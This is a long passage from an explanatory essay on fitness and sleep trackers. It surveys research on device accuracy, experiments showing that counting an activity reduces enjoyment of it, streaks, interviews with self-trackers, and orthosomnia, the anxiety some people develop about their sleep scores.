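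If an AI coach takes unusually low scores at face value, its advice can appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose it recommends skipping afternoon coffee whenever a user's sleep score is 10 points below her average. The next night's score will tend to be better even if coffee has no effect on her, because an unusually low score is partly bad luck, which rarely repeats. After a few months, the advice will have an impressive record. A fairer test would compare many nights with and without afternoon coffee, chosen in advance. She could also check the score against a second measure whose errors are unrelated to the score's, such as how alert she feels at noon.

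The figure of one half is invented, but sleep trackers do make large errors. Laboratories measure sleep stages by polysomnography, which records brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. Wearables mostly infer the stages from movement and pulse. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (2025) compared wearables with polysomnography using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Apple Watch Series 8 reached 0.53, the Fitbit Sense 0.42, the WHOOP 4.0 0.37 and the Garmin Vivosmart 4 0.21. Human technicians scoring the same recordings reach about 0.75 with each other.

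Even the ranking of devices varies between tests. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* (2025) describes an earlier test of 75 people in which the Apple Watch 8 and the Oura Ring 3 scored in the lower band, between 0.2 and 0.4, behind watches from Google, Samsung and Fitbit. Klier, Masur and Düking (2026), in *Consumer-oriented (wearable) sleep technology*, reviewed 21 studies and found the evidence weakest for sleep stages. They warn that daily feedback encourages people to read too much into single nights, which can mislead their training and distress some of them.

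Averaging a week of scores would reduce random error, but not errors that always go in the same direction. Trackers that rely on movement tend to count lying still as sleep, so they overestimate sleep on most nights. Calorie estimates can have the same problem. In *Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates*, Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026) had 58 adults pedal an exercise bike while wearing four watches and a mask that analyzed their breathing. The average error was 32% for Fitbit, 36% for Apple, 66% for Samsung and 78% for Garmin. Samsung and Garmin consistently overestimated, and errors grew with body fat, so a person using a watch to lose weight may get the least reliable numbers. Skin tone made no clear difference, although only four participants were in the darkest of the three groups.

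Calorie errors are smaller in some conditions. *Comparison of smartwatch-derived energy expenditure estimation during outdoor activities* (Cho, Campillo Rodriguez and Slade, 2026) reports an average error of 13% for an Apple Watch set to its outdoor walking mode, against 29% to 35% for a Fitbit without a dedicated mode. Both watches were old models. For the newer Pixel Watch 3, *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (2026) reports an average calorie error of 15%. The watch also estimates VO2 max, the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise and a standard measure of fitness. Its estimates averaged about 50, which was almost exactly right, but an individual's reading could be off by 12 in either direction. A user whose reading rises 3 points over a month of training can't tell from the watch whether she is fitter.

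Rare, huge errors in a metric do the most harm when someone tries to maximize it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that over-optimizing a measure may be useless or may actively harm the goal, depending on how often the gap between measure and goal takes extreme values. In the bike experiment, Kostrna and colleagues removed seven Fitbit readings, about 13% of the total, that were more than four and a half times the true figure. A user who repeated the workout with her highest recorded calorie burn could well be choosing it because of a sensor error.

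## Experiments on tracking, enjoyment and motivation

The woman by the canal walks for her health and because she enjoys it. A more accurate step counter and a better-chosen target would help with her health, but counting her steps might still make the walk less enjoyable. Researchers have tested whether counting has this effect by showing some people a count of their activity and hiding it from others.

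### Etkin's six experiments

The best-known tests are in *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, a 2016 paper by Jordan Etkin, a marketing professor at Duke University. An article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, describes six experiments in which people colored, walked or read.

In Etkin's first experiment, 105 students colored simple shapes for ten minutes. Etkin told some of them, as they worked, how many shapes they had completed. These students colored more shapes than the others, but they enjoyed it less and their coloring was less creative.

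In the second experiment, 95 students recorded their thoughts while walking over a day. Etkin offered one group a pedometer, which all but four accepted, and told them to check it regularly. The other group wore pedometers with the display taped shut and believed they were testing the device's comfort. Students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed it less. Discomfort can't explain the difference, because both groups wore the device. Compulsion can't explain it either, because the students who saw their steps had agreed to wear the pedometer.

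However, the instruction to keep checking could have turned the walk into a chore. In a third experiment, with 100 participants, Etkin told some of the people with a visible display to look only if they wanted to. Of these, 71% later said they had checked regularly. Again, people who could see their steps walked farther and enjoyed it less. They also said walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

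Etkin concluded that people who "self-select into measurement" are the ones it hurts, which goes a little further than the design allows. Nearly everyone accepted a pedometer for the day, so the result shows that agreeing to be tracked doesn't protect people. These students may have little in common with people who buy a tracker.

The other three experiments used reading. In the fourth, 310 participants read for eight minutes, and some of them saw a count of the pages they had finished. Etkin described the reading as fun to one group and as useful and educational to another, and gave a third group no description. The count made reading feel more like work and less enjoyable, except among people told that the reading was useful.

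In the fifth experiment, 236 participants read for eight minutes, some with a count showing, and then for two more minutes without one. Those who had seen the count read less in the last two minutes than those who hadn't. Some participants had to remember an eight-digit number during the first eight minutes. They read less than the others but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction alone doesn't explain the loss of enjoyment.

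In the last experiment, half of the 66 participants could see how much they had read by moving the cursor to a corner of the screen. These participants read more pages in eight minutes than the rest but were less likely to keep reading afterwards, even though checking the count was optional.

### Why a count might make leisure feel like work

Etkin's explanation is that counting draws people's attention to their output. Someone coloring for fun might think about the colors, but with a running total she thinks about how much she has finished, as she would at a job. She then works faster, enjoys it less, and has less reason to continue when her output isn't being counted.

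The exception for useful reading fits this explanation. A person who reads to learn something is already thinking about what she will get out of it, so a page count doesn't change her attitude much.

The results on stopping are more ambiguous. Readers who saw a page count had read more pages by the end of the eight minutes, so they may simply have been more tired or felt they had read enough. Their lower enjoyment favors Etkin's explanation, but stopping everyone after the same number of pages would be a better test.

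If Etkin is right, a step counter that records every walk takes more enjoyment from walks people take for pleasure than from those they take for their health, which have little enjoyment to lose. Losing that enjoyment could eventually harm their health too. *The Use of Wearable Activity Trackers Among Older Adults* notes that intrinsic motivation has consistently predicted who stays active in the long run. A tracker could therefore raise people's step counts at first but leave them walking less later.

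### Paid to color, or paying to cycle

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Flora and Brown (2021) argue that Etkin's experiments don't justify her conclusions. They write as behavior analysts, whose field depends on measuring what people do, and they acknowledge that her findings, if correct, would cast doubt on its methods.

One objection is that Etkin paid her participants, which makes it doubtful that they found the tasks interesting. But she paid people both with and without a count, so payment can't explain why the groups differed. It may even have hidden part of the effect, because a paid task probably feels somewhat like work from the start. The objection is a better reason for caution about applying the results to people's hobbies, since most ratings of enjoyment and interest were between neutral and mildly positive, regardless of condition.

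Flora and Brown also point out that in several experiments, ratings varied more within each group than between groups, in some cases more than twice as much. If the two averages differed by half a standard deviation and ratings followed a normal distribution, about 31% of people with a count would still enjoy the activity more than the average person without one. An average effect of that size would be worth knowing about, but many users wouldn't notice any harm.

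The short tasks are a more serious problem. Apart from the pedometers, which people wore for a day, no activity lasted more than ten minutes. After a few weeks, people may get used to a count, come to like it, or come to resent it.

To study people with a longer history, Flora and Brown surveyed 34 keen cyclists, 16 at a training camp in Mallorca and 18 from a triathlon club in Ohio. Both groups averaged about 3,800 kilometers a year, and 32 of the 34 cyclists used a bike computer, which shows measurements such as speed, power and heart rate. On a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, the Mallorca group rated the computer's effect on their enjoyment 4.9 on average, and the triathletes rated it 6.0.

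The survey shows that tracking and enjoyment can coexist for decades, but it is weak evidence of how tracking affects cyclists in general. Riders whose computers spoiled cycling for them would probably have stopped using them or given up the sport, so they would be less likely to be at a training camp with one. The survey also had no comparison group and relied on people's own judgment of what the computer did for them. *The double-edged sword of self-tracking*, which studies performance-oriented cyclists and triathletes, cites research that found joy and pride among people who track their sport, but also dependence on the technology and reduced enjoyment of movement.

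Flora and Brown's best point may be that an activity can't always be clearly separated from the numbers used to measure it. One cyclist enjoys a leisurely ride through a forest with friends, while another enjoys riding up the steepest road in town at her highest power output, and the number is part of her fun.

A direct replication of Etkin's study would settle more than either side's arguments. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* introduces a database that pairs more than 4,400 published findings with attempts to repeat them. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, the database's page for the journal that published Etkin's paper, lists 38 papers, but not hers. The database records failed replications for 24 of them, mixed results for seven and successes for seven. The failures include a later paper about work and leisure that Etkin wrote with a colleague. Researchers often choose to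 replicate findings they doubt, so these figures probably exaggerate how unreliable the journal is, but they are still a reason for caution about results that only one researcher has reported.

### The older dispute about rewards

This disagreement continues a much older one about rewards. In a typical experiment, researchers reward some people for doing an activity they already like. They then stop the rewards and see whether these people do less of it than people who were never rewarded. Psychologists who believe in an undermining effect say that rewards can make play feel like work and reduce people's interest in it. Their opponents say that rewards can increase interest, output and even creativity. According to Flora and Brown, each side has meta-analyses that support it.

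Flora and Brown take the second view, arguing that a reward increases whatever aspect of behavior it depends on. On this account, a prize for the most drawings would lead to many hasty ones, while a prize for inventive drawings would encourage people to be more inventive.

Self-determination theory, an influential theory of motivation, could help reconcile some of these findings. It holds that people need to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. *Self-tracking in effortful activities* (Jin, Halvari and colleagues, 2020) explains that, under this theory, rewards and feedback reduce enjoyment if people feel controlled by them, and increase it if they show people that they are good at something.

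Etkin's coloring result fits both sides' views of rewards. If a rising count works as a reward, it rewards speed, so a behavior analyst would also expect more shapes and less creativity. The sides disagree about whether people also lose interest. Etkin measured enjoyment directly, so her results don't depend on which side is right about rewards.

### Tracking a difficult task

Jin and colleagues suspected that Etkin's tasks were too easy for a count to make anyone feel competent. They gave American adults harder tasks in three online experiments. Some participants saw a running tally of their attempts and correct answers, while others saw a picture in its place. Everyone learned whether each answer was right.

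In the first experiment, 222 people solved riddles for six minutes. The tally raised women's sense of competence from 3.1 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly change men's. In the next two experiments, 226 people solved math problems and 327 unscrambled words, and the researchers also measured enjoyment. Before the word task, they told half the participants that they had outperformed 90% of people in a practice round. The table shows average enjoyment out of 7.

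| Task and participants | Without a tally | With a tally |
|---|---|---|
| Math problems, women | 4.17 | 5.06 |
| Math problems, men | 4.84 | 4.29 |
| Word puzzles, women | 4.03 | 4.73 |
| Word puzzles, men | 4.91 | 4.19 |
| Word puzzles after praise, women | 5.27 | 4.93 |
| Word puzzles after praise, men | 4.97 | 4.43 |

Men's enjoyment fell each time, as Etkin would predict, but only the two increases among women are statistically significant.

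Jin and colleagues think the tally helped women because they tended to underrate themselves. Before the math task, women expected to solve an average of 6.5 problems and men 8.7, yet they did equally well. The praise was meant to remove this difference in confidence, and the benefit of the tally disappeared along with it. This suggests that a coach should pay more attention to a user's confidence than to her sex. However, the evidence from the praise experiment is weak. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. By the more usual two-tailed standard, praise did not significantly change the effect of the tally on any of their three measures.

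These findings limit Etkin's conclusion without contradicting it. Math problems probably feel like work already, so there is less playfulness for a tally to remove. The tally also showed how many answers were correct, which is some indication of skill. A running time might similarly show a beginner that she is better than she thought, but a step count gives very little information about how well someone walks. When Jin and colleagues gave 162 people easier riddles with hints, the tally made neither women nor men feel significantly more competent.

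### Tracking and well-being across many studies

*Self-quantification and consumer well-being* (Jain, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 88 studies of wearables and tracking apps, with 42,102 respondents in total. The subset that measured the link between tracking and well-being gave 31 results from 14,578 people. The average correlation was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the differences in well-being between people.

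The results also varied widely around the average, and nearly all of that variation (98%) reflected real differences between the studies. The reported figures imply that the true correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.35, so if they are normally distributed, roughly a third are negative.

Jain and colleagues then used a statistical model to separate a direct link between tracking and well-being from an indirect one through body image and self-esteem. People who tracked themselves had more concerns about their bodies (a link of 0.51). Those concerns went with lower well-being, both directly (−0.48) and through lower self-esteem (−0.59, then 0.45). Multiplying along each path and adding the results gives the indirect link:

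0.51 × (−0.48 − 0.59 × 0.45) ≈ −0.38

The direct link was 0.56, and the total link was 0.18. Jain and colleagues interpret this to mean that tracking has a benefit, which body image concerns partly offset.

The model can't show that tracking causes those concerns, since people who already worry about their bodies may be more likely to buy a tracker. The link between tracking and body image also comes from only six results, and the link between self-esteem and well-being from only three, covering 537 people. The direct link of 0.56 is an estimate for people with the same level of concern about their bodies, so a new tracker shouldn't be expected to improve well-being by that much.

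Differences between the studies help explain why Etkin's results look worse than the average. In the meta-analysis, the correlation was −0.10 among students, who took part in all but one of her experiments, and about 0.22 in other groups. Jain and colleagues suggest that patients, older adults and athletes have practical reasons to track themselves, such as recovery or fitness, while students are more influenced by trends. That would fit Etkin's finding that a count does no harm when people see an activity as useful. The correlation was also higher in surveys (0.19) than in experiments (about −0.03). This difference wasn't statistically significant, but one would expect it if happier people are more inclined to track themselves.

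Assigning participants a goal, such as 10,000 steps a day, had no detectable effect on well-being. Jain and colleagues had expected assigned goals to be less beneficial. They suggest that participants without an assigned goal may have set their own, which would hide the effect. The result therefore doesn't show that a coach can set targets without harming well-being.

### Do trackers make people more active?

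Etkin's tracked participants did more of each activity while the count was visible, and longer studies have also found that people with trackers move more. Live Science's *Counting Steps* cites one in which older women became more active over four months. An experiment reported by Medical Xpress (2022) found that people walked more when tracked, even without goals or incentives. This effect is hard to measure because researchers need to know how much people walk without a pedometer. Tayler, one of the experiment's researchers, said that insurers could hand out basic trackers and expect people to walk more "as long as they put them on".

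In a two-year weight-loss trial described by Medical Xpress (2024), everyone followed the same low-calorie diet and exercise routine and received the same support. One group wore activity trackers and the other logged its activity by hand on a website. The groups had lost similar amounts of weight after six months, but at 12, 18 and 24 months the people who logged by hand had lost significantly more. The researchers had no clear explanation, but suggested that people with trackers may have paid more attention to the technology than to their exercise. The trial suggests that automatic recording can have a disadvantage, but it isn't evidence against tracking in general, since both groups recorded their activity.

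Apps often add competitions and other game features to tracking. *A field experiment on gamification of physical activity* (2024) gave people trackers for four weeks and randomly assigned each person to a competitive, cooperative or mixed game design, or to tracking alone. At the end, intrinsic motivation was no different with game features than without them. Because everyone had a tracker, the experiment can't show whether tracking itself changed motivation.

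In two experiments with 331 participants, Pettinico and Milne (2017), in *Living by the numbers*, found that people expected to be more motivated if they could track their progress, though older participants were less convinced. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found that people prefer to track behavior they consider important and within their control. If this preference extends to activities they value for pleasure, they may choose to track activities that tracking can make less enjoyable.

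### Broken streaks

Many apps count streaks, which are unbroken runs of days or sessions in which the user met a target. According to the University of Delaware's *Lerner Professor Researches How Streaks Motivate Us*, Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks after a man they knew told them that something he had been logging no longer seemed so important because he had forgotten to track it the week before. Silverman wondered why missing one entry should change how much he got out of it.

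Silverman and Barasch ran seven experiments with more than 4,000 participants, as they explain in INSEAD Knowledge. People were more likely to continue a behavior when an app or other record highlighted that they had recently repeated it, and less likely to continue when it highlighted a broken streak. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports that the gap in likelihood between intact and broken streaks was larger when people blamed themselves for the break than when they blamed something outside their control, and smaller when they had a chance to repair the streak.

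If a woman walks 7,000 steps a day for 60 days and then misses a day, her step total for the 61 days is less than 2% lower than it would have been, but her streak returns to zero. The mortality data on daily step patterns give her little reason to worry about one missed day. The streak still gives her a reason to go out walking just before midnight to keep it, and to stop trying if she loses it.

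Self-blame makes losing a streak worse for people who are already hard on themselves. A user who thinks "the battery died" will probably recover more easily than one who thinks "I was lazy", even if both lost the same streak. Letting users repair a streak should reduce the damage, but it also keeps them attached to the streak. Barasch told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that streaks are "a win-win", because they help people do what they want to do and the engagement brings in money for the company. That is true while the streak serves the user's own goal, but the company also earns money from a user who opens the app only to protect a streak she no longer enjoys.

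### When the tracker is missing

People who have grown used to a tracker may also lose motivation and become less active when it isn't available. Attig and Franke (2018) call this a dependency in *I track, therefore I walk*. A walker with this dependency might skip her usual walk while her watch is charging because the steps won't count, even though the walk would do her just as much good.

Etkin's fifth experiment found a similar drop when the page count disappeared, but after only eight minutes and with a task that participants hadn't chosen. To find out whether such effects carry over to everyday life, Attig and Franke studied 210 people who already used activity trackers. Their work is therefore more relevant to people with an AI coach, who may have worn a device for years.

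The cause is harder to establish in a group like this. Some people may have bought a tracker because they had always struggled to exercise without one. If they walked less without it, they would be returning to their old habits, and the tracker would have helped them whenever they wore it. For others, the tracker may have replaced the pleasure they took in walking. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how much people walked and how much they enjoyed it before they got the device. They could then hide the display from a randomly chosen half of long-term users for a month, as Etkin did with tape for a day, and compare both groups' walking and enjoyment with their levels before the tracker.

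## How people live with their numbers: interviews and fieldwork

Some researchers interview people who have tracked themselves for months or years to learn what a ten-minute experiment can't show, such as how someone comes to plan her evenings around a step count. Others do ethnography, which means spending a long time among a group, joining in what its members do and keeping notes. These researchers have met people who gave up rest, company or their own sense of how they felt for the sake of a number, and others who used a number for a while, questioned it and dropped it.

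### What the designers expected

In *Data for life*, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll (2016) studied the people who make and sell trackers. She did fieldwork at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas in 2014 and 2015, touring the exhibits and attending panels on digital health. One company showed a fork that vibrates when bites are less than ten seconds apart. In a Fitbit advertisement, a man about to catch a train walked instead, to collect a "potential 2000 steps".

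By the second year, almost a decade before WHOOP launched its AI coach, many executives had decided that customers didn't want numbers. The head of one company said 90 to 95% of people aren't motivated by looking at data. A medical officer at another said, "You need a coach, feedback, a sense of accountability."

Schüll thinks the self-tracking industry had in mind a customer who wants to hand over responsibility for her health, whereas scholars often describe self-tracking as a way of making people responsible for their own. The moderator of one panel said, "I don't want to track – I want it to be done for me." The products would monitor the customer's behavior and steer it with what Schüll calls micronudges, small prompts based on data and timed to the moment of decision. An economist at a health foundation imagined software that would dim the screen after an episode of a television drama,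 so that the viewer would have to choose to keep watching.

Schüll observed designers and marketers, so her fieldwork is evidence of what companies hoped users would do. In *Sensing Health*, Kressbach (2024) describes receiving such a prompt while resting on her couch. Her Apple Watch vibrated and displayed a message suggesting a brisk five-minute walk to burn the 16 calories left in her daily goal. Her shoulders tensed as she read it, and she had to make herself relax, telling herself that "sixteen calories is nothing". Apple describes these daily reminders as coaching. Kressbach was writing a book about such devices and probably noticed more than most wearers would, but her account shows that ignoring a prompt can take some effort.

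### When the number wins

*The double-edged sword of self-tracking* examines technostress, or stress caused by digital technology, in triathletes, who were chosen because they can measure all three of their sports. It draws on interviews with 13 German amateurs in early 2023, which averaged 80 minutes each. The athletes typically trained 10 to 13 hours a week.

The researchers sorted the athletes' complaints into 16 kinds of stress. The most common, recorded in 113 passages, was letting the device's data determine their training. One man said he would extend a long ride to reach 100 kilometers, which made little sense as training and which "you only do for the numbers". Another finished the Berlin Marathon, saw that his watch had recorded only 41.9 kilometers, and briefly considered running the missing 300 meters.

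Some athletes also trust the data over how they feel. One woman trained six times a week and felt fine until her watch displayed "loss of form". She said she wouldn't have felt out of form without the display. For another, a high heart-rate reading could spoil a run that had felt good. She had also spent two hours of a vacation trying to upload a workout.

But people don't accept every score. One man described waking up fully rested, seeing a sleep score of 65% and deciding that it was going to be a bad day after all. He responded, "Come on, watch, leave me alone!" Yet when the interviewer asked how it felt to be told he was losing form, he said it felt really bad. He could mock the sleep score, perhaps because he cared more about his fitness than his sleep.

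These interviews can't show how common such stress is. The researchers picked out passages in which athletes judged their technology negatively, and the 113 passages could have come from just a few athletes.

Trying to extend a streak can also keep someone exercising when they need rest. Nicholls and Ogden (2024), in *Rationalising a spectrum of problematic exercise*, interviewed 19 adults in the United Kingdom who exercised for at least three hours a week. One of them, Richard, who was 56, ran every day and numbered each run on Strava because he was trying to set his longest streak. He had strain injuries in his leg and ankle that he thought would probably clear up if he rested for a week, but he said "I'm not having a week off." His wife considered him a bit obsessive. He disagreed, but wondered aloud whether disagreeing was the first sign of obsession.

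Silverman and Barasch's experiments showed that people are less likely to continue after a streak breaks. But an unbroken streak can make it too hard to stop, as Richard's case illustrates. Other people in the same study as Richard enjoyed tracking, and some found it helped them avoid overtraining.

Complaints on social media show some of the experiences of people who would never volunteer for an interview. For *Living well?* (2025), Sheen, Porter and colleagues collected 58,881 posts on X about five of the highest-earning fitness apps and kept the 13,799 flagged by a list of negative words. They used software to group these posts by topic, then read 20 representative posts for each topic they kept. One user missed a day and lost a meal-logging streak three days short of 100. Another wrote "Shouldn't matter… (but does)" after their phone died during a personal-best half marathon in training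 and recorded none of it.

Because of how these posts were selected, they can't be used to estimate how many users are unhappy. The label "negative" is also doubtful, because the word list counted words such as "loss" as negative, and loss is often good news on a weight-loss app. About 61% of the posts concerned MyFitnessPal, a calorie counter, and many were jokes. The posts are better evidence of the range of complaints, which included shame about what people had eaten and irritation at reminders to log it.

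### When people change or drop the number

In *This One Does Not Go Up to 11*, Nafus and Sherman (2014) found that members of the Quantified Self movement, who track themselves more than almost anyone, were not especially fixated on metrics. The two anthropologists, who worked at Intel, began attending the movement's meetings and conferences in 2011. They also interviewed 16 members in the United States and Europe and tried out tracking tools themselves. To their surprise, most members didn't hold tightly to standard ideas of what is healthy.

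A member named Michael tracked his sleep, mood, food, exercise, weight and use of time, though rarely all at once. He started tracking when he wanted to build a habit or understand something about his body. His sleep data, for instance, led him to try going to bed at nine. Once a habit stuck, he usually stopped recording it, and he didn't consider that a failure. He saw tracking, like Buddhist meditation, as a way to notice what he was doing.

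Nafus and Sherman call this soft resistance. Members design their own projects, collect the data and decide what it means, and they change what they track as their priorities change. This makes it hard for companies to combine members' data, since someone may use one device for three weeks and then switch to another. It also means members don't simply accept the definition of "healthy" built into a device. The resistance is soft because it is only partial. Members still depend on commercial devices and share many of the assumptions behind them.

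Frequent switching also gives a metric less time to crowd out other things, but it doesn't guarantee a relaxed attitude. Michael's morning routine included weighing himself, push-ups, meditation and a writing exercise that software analyzed for mood, and he said that if he skipped it he was "off for the rest of the day". Nafus and Sherman considered the idea that he had a desperate need for control and rejected it, though another observer might disagree.

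Some members avoided automatic recording, though designers at the Las Vegas show saw it as progress. One had a monitor that could upload glucose levels automatically but went back to entering them by hand, explaining, "When it's all automatic, you aren't really aware of what it is saying". Entering a reading by hand gave the member a moment to connect it with a meal or a bodily feeling. An AI coach that collects and interprets everything automatically removes that moment, unless it asks the user what she makes of the reading.

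A person can let a number control their behavior while also manipulating it. In *An Anxious Alliance*, Williams (2015), a researcher who had criticized diet and exercise apps, describes several years of using them himself, beginning in 2012. He lost 24 pounds in a year. He knew that his app's calorie budget relied on rough estimates, yet he found himself measuring out exactly seven evenly sized almonds for a snack. He avoided foods that were hard to enter and checked his apps before planning an evening out.

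Williams also falsified his records, overstating what he had eaten or understating his exercise. He wondered whether these small rebellions helped him come to terms with so much calculation. He enjoyed the slow work of logging, which could take 40 taps and scrolls for one meal, because it made him think about the food and the day. When he later tracked less, he mostly didn't worry, because many of his habits had lasted. But by then he had started tracking his weightlifting and trying to optimize his sleep. He felt he had been managing himself "by proxy".

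Most tracker owners are less committed than Williams or Michael. Rooksby, Rost and colleagues (2014), in *Personal Tracking as Lived Informatics*, interviewed users of activity trackers and found that tracking was often social and that people mixed several trackers without much of a system, even when two did the same job. According to the paper's entry in the United Kingdom's 2021 research assessment, the study lasted a month and involved 22 people, who combined, shared and abandoned trackers. They often used the data to make decisions about the same day or the near future.

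Rooksby and colleagues distinguish goal-driven tracking from documentary tracking, in which people want a record of what they did. Someone who records her walks as a diary has no target to overshoot. If an AI coach treats her record as a request for improvement and proposes a weekly increase, it gives her a goal she never had. Epstein, Ping and colleagues (2015), in *A Lived Informatics Model of Personal Informatics*, similarly criticize earlier research for largely assuming that people track themselves to change their behavior. Another ethnography, *From data fetishism to quantifying selves*, found people using data to be more mindful, to resist social norms and to tell others about their lives.

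### Who takes part in these studies

These studies are not evidence that either pattern is more common. The researchers who found people struggling with their numbers were mostly looking for problems, among competitive athletes, frequent exercisers or negative posts. Nafus and Sherman studied enthusiasts who had joined a movement devoted to learning from data.

The movement's public speakers were an even more unusual group. In *Understanding Quantified-Selfers' Practices in Collecting and Exploring Personal Data*, Choe, Lee and colleagues analyzed 52 recorded talks by members about their own tracking. Of the speakers, 79% were men and 40% worked at startups. Half had tracked for eight months or less. The organizers asked every speaker to explain what they had learned, which favors stories with a lesson. Someone who had tracked for a year and learned nothing, or had become miserable, would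 have less reason to volunteer.

Commercial interests may also have influenced what people said. Many members built or sold trackers, and Quantified Self says on its website that Intel, which employed Nafus and Sherman, was a sponsor. The two anthropologists disclose their own work on data tools for the movement.

Interviews with current users leave out people who have quit. Schüll cites industry reports that a third of people stop tracking within six months. Epstein and colleagues reduced this problem by surveying past and present users, including 105 people who had tracked their physical activity and 99 who had tracked their finances.

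Another weakness is that someone recalling a decision months later may give a number more credit or blame than it deserves. Williams kept notes at the time, which helps, but he studied only himself. None of these studies has a comparison group. Richard might have run through his injuries without Strava, as many runners did before it existed.

### Displacement or a change of mind

The man who rides on to 100 kilometers is an easy case, because he thinks the extra distance is pointless. It is often harder to tell whether a metric has displaced someone's goal, because people's goals change. A woman who starts running for her health might, after two years, care about her streak for its own sake, much as a collector cares about a complete set. If she still thinks the streak is worth the time and the sore knees, it has become one of her goals rather than displacing one.

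One way to check whether someone is over-optimizing a metric is to ask whether they would do the same thing if nothing recorded it. This test works for a triathlete who would cut a run short to charge her watch, but it is unfair to someone like Flora and Brown's cyclist, whose power output is part of her fun. A better sign is whether anything besides the number, such as pain, boredom or an invitation to lunch, can still change the person's behavior.

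Trusting a number over a feeling isn't always a mistake, either. Angela, another member whom Nafus and Sherman describe, thought she loved her job until she used an app that asked her to rate her mood several times a day. Her scores at work were awful. She realized she was less happy there than she had believed, and eventually quit. The triathlete with the low sleep score also trusted a number over his own impression, but his score was a device's estimate, which is a poor guide to any single night. Angela's scores were her own reports of how she felt at the time, so they were good evidence about whether she enjoyed her work. She also had time to think before she acted. Her story ends when she leaves the job, so it is unclear whether she was happier afterwards.

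Asking people whether they are content with their tracking isn't enough to establish whether it harms them. Before their interviews, none of Nicholls and Ogden's 19 participants agreed that exercise was a problem for them. During interviews of about half an hour, three seemed to identify with the idea of exercise addiction and five were unsure. Nicholls and Ogden found that participants tended to rationalize their choices, judging that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks even when exercise was harming them.

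Richard may sincerely believe that running every day is worth a sore ankle, and he is entitled to think so. His view would be more convincing if he had rested for a few weeks, seen what life was like without the streak, and chosen to start again. But he can't make that comparison without losing the streak, because a single day off would end it.

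## Tracking and distress about sleep, food, exercise and the heart

As with Richard and Strava, it is often hard to tell whether tracking causes people's distress. People who already worry about their sleep, weight or heart have more reason to buy a tracker, so surveys alone can't show whether tracking is the cause. Researchers can find out by randomly assigning who tracks or which score each person sees.

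### Sleep scores

A 39-year-old man known as Mr. R had slept badly now and then since starting a new job several years earlier. His girlfriend gave him a sleep tracker, and he concluded from its data that he felt tired and irritable only after nights of less than eight hours. He tried to get at least eight hours every night and went to bed worrying about what the tracker would show in the morning.

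Baron and colleagues (2017) described Mr. R and two other patients in *Orthosomnia*. They proposed that word for a preoccupation with perfect sleep data, which may itself worsen sleep, and modeled it on orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Rush University's *Sleep Trackers Can Prompt Sleep Problems* recounts all three cases. Ms. B, who was 27, woke up feeling unrefreshed, and her tracker also indicated poor sleep. When a night in a sleep laboratory showed plenty of deep sleep, she asked, "Then why does my Fitbit say I am sleeping poorly?"

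All three patients spent more and more time in bed to raise their sleep totals, which sleep therapists advise against. But the third patient, a 69-year-old man, also benefited from his tracker. It helped lead to a diagnosis of sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep, and he was able to stop taking sleeping pills.

Pham (2026), in a paper also called *Orthosomnia*, explains how a tracker might make sleep worse. Sleep depends partly on processes that run automatically when a person is calm, and watching for sleep or trying hard to sleep interferes with them. Someone who expects a sleep score in the morning has a reason to do both. If she treats an ordinary bad night as a problem to solve, she will try harder the next night and may sleep worse.

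The three cases show that patients like this exist, but not that trackers made them ill. All three patients were already seeking treatment, and Mr. R's trouble began years before his girlfriend gave him a tracker.

Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend heavily on the definition. Jahrami, Trabelsi and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample*, surveyed 523 adults. Participants counted as cases if they regularly used a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, and scored high on a questionnaire about sleep anxiety without having severe general anxiety. The share of the sample with orthosomnia was 3.0% with a strict cutoff on the questionnaire, 8.6% with a moderate one and 14.0% with a lenient one. Among the 187 people who used trackers, the share ranged from 9% to 39%.

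Half the participants were 21 or younger and 81% were women, so the sample doesn't represent the general population well. The definition is a bigger problem. *Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* points out that the sleep anxiety questionnaire was built from statements by people with insomnia and wasn't meant to measure orthosomnia. Someone with ordinary insomnia who wears a watch could therefore count as a case. Tracker users scored higher on the questionnaire, with a median of 35 against 30 for other people on a scale from 10 to 50, but anxious sleepers may be more likely to buy trackers.

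*Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, a study of London Marathon runners, found that those who used sleep trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. The paper suggests that they may have been trying too hard to sleep, or that the trackers of 2016 may have misled them about how they slept.

The best causal evidence comes from giving people false scores. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave 63 people with insomnia watches that recorded movement. When the participants got up, the watches showed made-up feedback on how efficiently they had slept. The researchers chose at random who got positive feedback and who got negative feedback.

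Bad scores made people feel sleepier and less alert by evening than good scores did. The difference in alertness was 0.79 standard deviations. If ratings followed a normal distribution, the average person with a good score felt more alert than about 79% of those with a bad score. But the two groups did about equally well on a test of sustained attention (the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, which wasn't statistically significant).

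This experiment assigned scores at random, which rules out self-selection. But everyone got a score, so it can't show whether bad scores made people feel worse or good scores made them feel better. It also lasted only a day, too short to show whether a run of bad scores would damage sleep itself. An earlier experiment suggests how that might happen. *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime Functioning in Insomnia* (Semler, 2005) found that when people with insomnia were falsely told they had slept badly, they had more negative thoughts, spent more of the day looking out for signs of poor sleep, and did more to protect themselves from its effects. Their measured sleep hadn't differed between the nights reported as good and those reported as bad.

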